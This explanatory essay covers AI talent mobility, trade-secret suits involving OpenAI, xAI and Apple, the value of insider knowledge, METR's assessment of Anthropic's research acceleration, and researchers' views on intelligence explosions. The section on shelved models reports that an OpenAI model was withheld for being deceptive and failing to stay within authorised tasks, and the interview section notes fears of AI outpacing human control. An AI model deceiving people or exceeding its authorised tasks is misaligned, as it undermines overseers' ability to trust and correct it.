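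To connect OpenAI with the alleged theft, xAI needed facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged Li to take or reveal secrets, or that it knew or had reason to know he was revealing them. Lin contrasted xAI's case with an earlier one in which a company allegedly received a technical report with a rival's name and the word "confidential" on the cover, along with a warning not to show it to others.

Lin also held that knowledge alone would not have been enough. Under the federal Act, a company acquires a secret only if it actively tries to get it. Hearing one in an interview doesn't count as acquiring it, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI later used what it heard.

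At this stage, Judge Lin decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, would not support a claim against OpenAI, which leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything from Li. xAI had asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence in its case against Li, but Lin said it should have finished investigating before it sued OpenAI. That is difficult when the best evidence is in the other company's records and in the memory of people who have joined it. But a weaker test would let any developer demand a rival's training code just because someone had changed jobs.

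In July OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

The ruling makes it safer for AI developers to interview a rival's staff about their work, as long as nobody asks for anything confidential. It may even give recruiters a reason not to ask whether a detail is secret. A former employer can make it harder for the hiring company to claim it didn't know by sending a letter that identifies the secrets, but the letter has to reveal roughly what they are.

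### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns consumer devices, not AI models, but it is a useful contrast because Apple alleges that the new employer took an active part in the theft of trade secrets. *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) describes the two former employees at the centre of the case: Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer who moved to OpenAI in January 2026.

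Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop, found a flaw that still let him into Apple's internal storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. It also alleges that he coached one of its employees, who later joined OpenAI, on how to copy files without the security team noticing.

Apple's allegations against Tan are about recruitment. It says he used its secret project names to question candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring batteries, circuit boards and other parts to "show and tell" interviews. He allegedly gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on leavers. Apple also says he advised them not to reveal where they were going, so that they would keep their access longer.

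OpenAI and both men deny the allegations and say Apple's case relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left. OpenAI also argues that Apple did not protect its secrets well enough, according to AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026). If a court agreed, the information would fail the first of the Act's three conditions.

Apple has got further than xAI did. Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in August Apple asked the court to stop the defendants from using or disclosing its information while the case continues. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) stresses that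 this order doesn't decide whether Apple's claims are true. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's request. Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information during the case.

OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that an Apple employee joined OpenAI for six months, learned about a new device and OpenAI's plans for future hardware, and then returned to Apple with confidential documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI's suggestion that he may have taken the job to steal the documents. Hines adds that, according to OpenAI, the employee presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request.

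OpenAI also accuses Apple of setting a trap for leavers. It says Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work files from private ones when they leave, and keeps access to those accounts afterwards. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes the countersuit as saying Apple can then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and OpenAI says Apple wants to frighten others out of following them.

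Apple denies using the returning employee to get OpenAI's secrets and calls the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case. It also says a court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information. This may refer to OpenAI's promise in October. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027.

Lin found that xAI's case lacked a senior person at the hiring company asking for the secrets. Apple's case will have this element if Apple can prove its account of the interviews, and OpenAI's countersuit will have it if OpenAI can prove its account of the presentation at Apple. Both cases also involve files, messages or physical parts, which leave evidence that a researcher's memory of which training setting works does not.

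### How knowledge ages during a waiting period

A non-compete or garden leave delays a leaver's move until some of their knowledge is out of date, and the employer doesn't have to prove that anyone took anything. How much protection the delay gives depends on how fast the field changes.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and their length is the time they take skilled people. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of about 2^(m/3.6) over m months.

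This measures what models can do rather than what researchers know, and better methods are only one cause of the growth, along with more compute and data. RAND's estimate of algorithmic progress, that compute needs halve every eight months, is a closer measure of how quickly methods become outdated. A researcher who returned after m months with no new knowledge would need 2^(m/8) times as much compute as someone with current methods.

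| Waiting period | Growth in task length | Extra compute needed with the old methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.8 times |

After a year's wait, the leaver's knowledge of the best models is badly out of date by the first measure, but the methods are still worth a good deal by the second. That second estimate probably exaggerates the loss, because a researcher on leave can read papers and try new public models.

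Some knowledge does go out of date about as fast as the models. Release plans and test results for an unreleased model lose most of their value once the model comes out. Reinforcement learning problems also become obsolete quickly, because better models solve them every time. Settings tuned to one model and one kind of chip may not suit the next model or chip.

Other knowledge lasts for years. Someone who can tell a harmless jump in a model's error from the start of a failed run will still have that skill after twelve months at home. Developers still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. Knowledge of failures falls in between. A warning about corrupted data stays useful, but an idea that failed on a small model may work on a larger one, as reinforcement learning did at DeepSeek.

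The history of reasoning models shows what different waits before joining a rival could have achieved. Suppose a researcher who knew the method behind o1 had left OpenAI in March 2024. After a three-month wait, the researcher could have taken the method to a rival before OpenAI announced o1. A six-month wait would have ended at about the time of the announcement, but the details would still have been valuable. By the end of a twelve-month wait, the basic method was public, and only the researcher's practical experience would still have been of much value to a rival.

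A wait of six to twelve months before joining a competitor can protect a simple secret until rivals discover it themselves, but it does much less to keep a leaver's skill from that competitor. It may also discourage people from moving at all, since they lose touch with unpublished work and the newest internal models while they wait.

### The case for free movement

The best-known argument for free movement is based on Silicon Valley. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared it with Route 128, a group of technology companies around Boston. Both regions were strong in electronics in the 1970s and ran into trouble in the 1980s, but Silicon Valley recovered better. Saxenian attributed this to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often, talked to friends at other companies and started their own, whereas the large companies around Boston kept more to themselves.

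Ronald Gilson offered a legal explanation in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. Gilson argued that each company would like to keep its own staff while hiring freely from others, but all of them may do better if none can stop its staff from leaving. California's law prevents companies from restricting their staff even when an individual company would benefit from doing so.

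Changes in the law within a state are better evidence than a comparison of two regions, because Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, generous investors and a different mix of industries, and California's rule was a century old before the valley took off. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employer about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that kept their bans. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers then moved 11% more often and that new recruits earned 4% more.

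Free movement may also increase invention. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) studied changes in noncompete enforceability in many states and found that a typical increase led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years. This fits the evidence that companies learn from the people they hire.

A ban on non-competes can let researchers start a rival company soon after leaving an employer, as Anthropic's founders did. They already had their first large model by December 2021, when an enforceable twelve-month non-compete would hardly have let them start work. The competition benefits customers who prefer Claude to ChatGPT, and researchers who can leave an employer whose approach to safety they distrust.

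Workers' freedom matters even if it doesn't affect innovation. Full pay makes up for lost income while a researcher waits to start a new job, but not for a year away from work they care about. Many non-competes don't protect secrets. Hines cites an OECD report of July 2026 that found non-competes are widespread in member countries and extend to low-paid workers. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

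### The case for restraint

The usual argument for non-competes is that companies invest less in research if rivals can get the results by hiring their researchers. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Jessica Jeffers, provides some evidence for this. Jeffers found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more after states made non-competes easier to enforce, but fewer people started new companies in those industries.

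AI developers seem to have enough incentive to invest without non-competes, since those in California spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Leavers can't take the data centres with them, and a lead of even a few months can bring in large revenues. But companies that can't keep people may publish less and tell each employee less, which would slow the spread of ideas that free movement is supposed to encourage. Restraints on staff don't necessarily make a company more open, though, since DeepMind restricted publication while also using non-competes.

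A separate argument for restrictions is security, which means keeping a dangerous method away from people who would misuse it, even if no company loses money. Aschenbrenner called for much tighter secrecy for this reason. Non-competes offer little protection against such misuse because they delay a researcher who tells the employer about a new job, but not one who sends files to a foreign government or talks too freely at a party. They also slow the spread of safety techniques, which the public would want every developer to have. Access controls and vetting address theft more directly, though they can't remove what a trusted employee legitimately knows.

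A short paid wait is easier to justify for the few people who know an important unreleased method than for every researcher. Those few would keep their salary, and their employer would have to decide whether the delay was worth paying for. The studies of state laws can't show whether this would work, because they mostly cover ordinary companies and longer, unpaid restrictions. DeepMind's policy is the closest real example, but nobody has published figures on whether it slowed DeepMind's rivals.

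## What employees of one developer know about another

A developer can learn about a rival without hiring from it, because its staff can test the rival's released models, read its papers and talk to friends who work there. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris and Anders, tried to estimate how much more a person would learn by working inside such a company. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that this inside information would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Most of that advantage concerns the employer itself. Staff often know little more about other developers than a well-connected outsider does, and some of what they believe about them is wrong.

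### The crystal-ball estimate

Shlegeris estimates that the private information he would learn by joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as seeing now everything he will know in 2.5 months, including published research and whatever rumours have reached him by then.

The crystal ball comparison combines different kinds of knowledge into one figure, so it doesn't mean that insiders learn each fact 2.5 months early. A new employee might hear about a model a month before the public, learn training details that the company will never publish, and hear nothing new about a rival's plans. The figure also depends on whom the person already knows. Shlegeris frequently talks to researchers at frontier developers. Those he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally pass on what seem to be important secrets.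 Someone without such contacts would gain more from the job.

The figure is Shlegeris's personal judgement, and he says he isn't very sure of it. It is close to the median answer of the company staff he asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked and would like someone to run a proper survey. Staff can judge the value of secrets he has never heard, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure. However, employees who discuss such questions with a safety researcher probably aren't typical.

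The amount of information that 2.5 months represents depends on how fast AI is progressing. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows by a factor of 2^(2.5/3.6), or 1.6, in 2.5 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow by a factor of 2.6.

### Useful for whom

Shlegeris counted information as useful only if it would help him make AI safer, so he put knowledge of safety work first. Staff know far more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, which problems come up, and how engineers deal with them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks that little information about it is public. Some employees told him that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risks, while others said it made little difference.

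He ranked knowledge of what models can do second and technical methods last. He doubts that developers have many important secret methods, since open models aren't far behind private ones, and he thinks most such secrets would have little to do with safety. In his view, no published change to network design since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, is important for understanding whether a model will pursue the goals its developers intend.

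A rival developer would probably rank these in almost the opposite order. Shlegeris would learn nothing about safety from a setting that keeps a long training run stable, but that setting might save a competitor weeks of work. His 2.5 months is therefore not an estimate of the head start a recruit gives a new employer, which could be much longer or close to nothing.

One reader objected in the comments on the essay that people learn more by running their own experiments, and by questioning colleagues who have run them, than by passively receiving the same information. If so, a job is worth more than the comparison with a crystal ball suggests. Similarly, Collins found that physicists often couldn't build a TEA laser after merely looking at one.

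Another reader thought working at a company could also make people less well informed. Employees who are sure their company has found the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups. A third reader objected to the comparison with open models because they may be much further behind on tasks other than coding and similar practical work. But this reader agreed that secret methods matter little at present and attributed most of the private models' lead to compute. Shlegeris accepts part of the objection because open models probably owe some of their ability to distillation, so their scores understate how far their developers' own methods lag.

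People also disagreed about how secret character training is. OpenAI publishes a long description of how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation of the training. That weakens Shlegeris's best example. However, he most wants to know how a company combines character training with the rest of its reinforcement learning, which a description of the desired behaviour doesn't reveal.

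### What staff knew about their own company and its rivals

Shlegeris's examples look quite different when the developer's own staff are separated from everyone else's.

| Case | The developer's own staff | Staff at rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling result (DeepMind, published in 2022) | Knew before publication | Some at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Finished pretraining about 7 months before release | Not reported |
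| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Had the project under way at least 10 months before release | Heard rumours; OpenAI wrongly assumed they knew the method |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Could test it before release | Most US staff did not expect it to be so good |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | Had it in use about a month before Anthropic published test results | Could read the results but not use the model |

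For seven months, OpenAI's staff could know that GPT-4 was more intelligent than outsiders had reason to expect, which was one of the biggest advantages insiders have had. Shlegeris thinks such long gaps have become rare because competition now pushes developers to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. When he wrote, Anthropic was not planning to release Mythos, but it had published test results after about a month, so outsiders had some idea of what the model could do.

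The Chinchilla result, DeepMind's 2022 finding on model size and training text, is the clearest case of several companies knowing something before it was public. Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it, but he does not say whether they worked it out themselves or heard about it. If he is right, some people at Anthropic already knew that the advice Jared Kaplan and others had given while at OpenAI was flawed.

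OpenAI's staff misjudged what other companies knew about the method behind o1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, assumed that the other companies had already discovered it. This is second-hand, but it fits Epoch AI's equally second-hand story that Anthropic rebuilt the method in the two weeks after o1's announcement, which it would not have needed to do if it had already known the method. A company that wrongly believes a secret is already out has less reason to protect it and may underestimate its own lead.

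OpenAI's staff also seem to have learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. Companies rarely announce such results, so a rival without this knowledge could have spent heavily on the same experiment.

DeepSeek-V3 surprised most people, including staff at American developers. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because DeepSeek had been publishing its methods. American researchers may not have paid enough attention, which would support the view that insiders overlook outside work. Even people with full access to a model can misjudge how successful it will be. ChatGPT's success surprised the people at OpenAI who had built it.

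### How compartmentalisation limits insiders

Employees don't know everything about their own company either. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't. Compartmentalisation is one reason the employee doesn't know the rest.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. Their reasoning comes largely from their 2025 workshop, which half of the specialists attended in person while the other half contributed separately. Each specialist first assessed possible leaks and defences in writing, and the team combined these ratings with the discussion. The specialists thought leaks through people were highly feasible whatever resources an attacker had. Software can't stop an employee from revealing something in conversation, but a company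 can limit how many people know enough to reveal a complete insight.

The RAND team describes five levels of protection, with stricter compartmentalisation from the second level up. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds a formal system for classifying information. At the fourth and fifth, researchers might have to work in isolated facilities and accept restrictions on their travel and communication. These restrictions would slow research, because an engineer improving one part of a training pipeline often needs to know how another part works. The framework doesn't show which level any particular developer has reached.

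Compartmentalisation can also make honest information misleading. Suppose a pretraining engineer tells a friend at a rival that the company's new model has trained well. The engineer has seen the pretraining results but not the later tests, in which the model did badly on practical tasks. The friend wrongly concludes that a strong release is coming.

Some kinds of information spread more widely inside a company than others. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR used the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models that the company never released. By using an unreleased model, most employees could therefore learn what it could do, but not how their colleagues had trained it.

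### Which knowledge about a rival is most reliable

These cases suggest that employees' knowledge of a rival developer tends to be most reliable when they can check it themselves, and least reliable when even the rival's own staff struggle to measure it.

| Rank | Knowledge about a rival | Best evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability of released models | Using and testing them | The developer may have tuned the model to well-known tests |
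| 2 | That a project exists | Rumours, press reports, hiring | The report may get the project's purpose or importance wrong |
| 3 | Capability of unreleased models | Published scores, accounts from people who have used them | The developer chooses what to publish, and early versions change |
| 4 | Training method | Papers, recruits, clues in a model's behaviour | Outsiders may guess a plausible method that the developer never used |
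| 5 | Pace of internal progress | Dated scores for a series of unreleased models | One strong model can look like a lasting acceleration |

Outsiders can know that a project exists without knowing how it works, as happened with OpenAI's Q* project. The press correctly reported that OpenAI had something important, but many outsiders were still guessing wrongly about the method after o1 came out.

Outsiders can be wrong even about basic quantities such as training compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models require. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. One online analyst had guessed 10²⁷ for Mythos,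 based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. That guess could still be right, since Mythos could be an exception. But the number of chips a company owns is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train a model, because it can use most of them for experiments or for serving customers.

The pace of internal progress is the last thing employees learn about a rival, because nobody can judge it from a single model. A researcher who hears that a rival has an extraordinary model still doesn't know whether the rival has begun to improve faster or has made one jump after a slow year. To tell which, the researcher would need scores for several of the rival's unreleased models and the dates they were ready.

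### How a rumour becomes a near-certainty

Most information about unreleased models and training methods comes by word of mouth, and people easily count the same rumour more than once. Suppose researchers at one developer think there is a 30% chance that a rival has halved its pretraining costs. An acquaintance then tells them that it has. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds they began with by the strength of the new evidence:

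new odds = old odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

A starting probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If people are four times as likely to make such a report when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63%.

If two more people say the same thing and all three have independent knowledge, the researchers should multiply the original odds by four three times, which gives odds of 27.4 and a probability of 96%. If the second and third people both heard the story from the first, the researchers should multiply by four only once.

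| What the researchers have heard | Justified probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One report | 63% |
| Three reports that all come from one person | 63% |
| Three reports, of which the second and third each raise the odds by half | 79% |
| Three independent reports | 96% |

Researchers who mistake the single source for three independent ones will be 96% sure of a claim that has only a 63% chance of being true. They might abandon a promising project to copy a method that doesn't exist.

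Some developers are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and Shlegeris often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another. Accurate information spreads quickly this way, but because so many people in the field know each other, a researcher can easily hear one story from people at three companies and think it has three sources. Asking each person how they know can help, since someone who has used a model is a much better source than someone who met a person who had. But people who are breaking a confidence have good reason not to name their source.

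A factor of four may also be too high for the most exciting rumours. People repeat stories about breakthroughs more readily than stories about ordinary progress, so false reports of breakthroughs also spread easily.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside examiner with access to internal records can replace some of this guesswork. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information.

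Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in a private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two and said that it might plausibly have passed that level.

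| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's prediction for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| METR, index scores for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, index scores for all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. That explanation no longer works when the unreleased models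 are included.

Insiders disagreed about their own company's progress. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result, so research as a whole may speed up by less. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Models improved a great deal between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

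In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on staff impressions from a survey with too few respondents and loosely worded questions.

Staff also gave different reasons for the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. New staff may therefore have contributed more to the acceleration when it began than they did later. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between recruits who came from rival developers and Anthropic's other hires.

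### What the redactions kept from rivals

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but some of that evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

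A rival that read the published version would learn roughly how fast Anthropic was improving, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. But it wouldn't learn what METR had seen about possible bottlenecks, information that would help it decide where to invest. McCandlish defended the redactions as commercially necessary but accepted that they made the work harder to check. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

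Those limits applied within METR too. Cotra, a METR employee and the author of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought it pointed to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, found it unsurprising because people at the leading companies had been saying in public for some time that what they saw inside alarmed them. Outsiders could have reached the same conclusion by believing them. On this view, insiders had an advantage partly because they didn't have to decide whether to trust these statements.

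They still had a considerable advantage on some safety questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later, which is longer than Shlegeris's 2.5 months. However, his figure is an average over everything an insider would know, and he chose it before the acceleration became clear. He had also predicted that inside knowledge would become more valuable if AI began to speed up a leading company's research, because the company would be under less pressure to release its best models.

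### Shelved models and published loss curves

Press reports can reveal an event inside a company without the evidence behind it. In September 2026 Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal added that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Rivals thus learned that the model existed and roughly what was wrong with it, which is more than they usually learn about a model that is never released. But they didn't learn what in its training had caused the problem, which would have helped them avoid it.

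Two months later, on 22 November, OpenAI disclosed information much closer to its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased model from that month. He wanted developers to use this measure to agree on limits to how fast they advance. He admitted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

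Loss is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Averaging this over a long text gives the loss L, and perplexity is the same quantity in a different form:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

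Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own capability curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after the company had redacted much of METR's evidence. The curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's overall index of capability. Before this, a rival's staff would have had to learn of such a gap from friends or rumours.

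A competitor could use such a curve to convert a fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. If loss follows a scaling law with an exponent b of 0.05, a 5% fall is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8. The curve alone doesn't show whether the developer used more chips or better methods, but McCandlish's statement about compute came out at almost the same time. If loss keeps falling while each training run stays under 10²⁶ FLOP, better methods and data must account for much of the improvement. A rival could therefore use the two disclosures to estimate how much Anthropic's private pretraining methods contribute, but it couldn't learn what those methods are.

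This would work only for pretraining. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Comparing companies is also unreliable unless they measure loss on the same text and in the same units. Because each company decides which models to include, a competitor can't tell whether the strongest model is missing.

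## Where 25 AI researchers agree and disagree about what comes next

Researchers who learn more about each other's models might also come to agree about where AI is heading. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers expect when AI systems can do AI research. Most thought AI would gradually take over the work and saw this as a serious risk. They disagreed about how hard this would be to achieve and whether progress would then speed up dramatically. Staff of frontier developers were more likely than academics to see a clear path. They may have better evidence, but people who already held that view may also be more likely to take those jobs.

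### The interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked at other companies and two at non-profit organisations.

The team found seven participants through their published papers, eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some contacts came from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study, so the sample probably contains more people who worry about AI than a random sample would. To counter this, the team asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

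Participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as AI building better AI, which builds still better AI even faster, until the process no longer needs people. Field read the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes. The team had Claude classify each transcript to chart participants' positions on the main questions. No second person repeated Field's work, so another reader might have counted some answers differently. The team calls the results a snapshot and does not claim that they show what AI researchers in general believe.

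### What most of them expected

| View | Number who expressed it | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 | 25 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 | 25 |
| AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it | 17 | 25 |
| Coding tools would gradually become autonomous researchers | 17 | 25 |
| Technical limits might prevent explosive growth | 16 | 25 |
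| Current trends are enough to reach AI that matches human researchers | 12 | 21 |
| Developers would keep such AI for internal use | 10 | 20 |
| Developers would release it to the public | 4 | 20 |

Most rows that give a number out of 25 count the transcripts that mention a theme. A researcher who didn't mention a risk may still believe in it, so actual agreement could be higher.

Participants described a similar path in which AI would first help researchers write code faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these fifteen thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

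Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could keep improving itself. Almost all favoured more transparency, for example by requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

### Where they parted

The main technical disagreement was whether current methods are enough for AI to match human researchers. In a later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 21 people who clearly addressed this, and 12 of them expected existing trends to continue until AI reached that level. The paper's own chart covers 22 people. Sceptics thought AI still needed a breakthrough in something like memory or creativity. One doctoral student argued that developers will struggle to train AI to find revolutionary ideas, because even experts can't recognise one in advance.

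One company researcher extrapolated from METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete. Assuming that this length doubled every four months, the researcher thought another five doublings might bring it to 40 hours. Five doublings multiply the length by 32, so this implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter and a date around spring 2027. Others did not share this confidence in trends. Epoch AI, which had earlier interviewed eight researchers on the same subject, noted that predictions for full automation of AI research ranged from years to centuries.

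Participants also disagreed about whether improvements would compound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, AI software becomes roughly 2^r times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1.5. After one doubling of effort, the same chips can do 2.8 times as much research (2^1.5). The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes only 71% as long (2/2.8). If r is 0.7, the chips can do only 1.6 times as much research, and the next doubling takes 23% longer. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

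Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates rest on limited data, and better software alone probably can't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

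The researchers agreed even less about what developers would do with an AI that could speed up research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 expected developers to keep such systems increasingly for internal use. Even adding the six who thought it would depend to the ten gives only 16, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

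The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 transcripts, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Limited compute came up in ten, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. A former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. The need for revenue and investment, a reason to release models, also came up in ten transcripts. Three participants doubted that a developer could keep its lead even if it hid the model, partly because staff would take what they knew to other companies. The rapid spread of reasoning models supports their view, although a developer whose AI made research much faster might stay ahead even if its older methods leaked.

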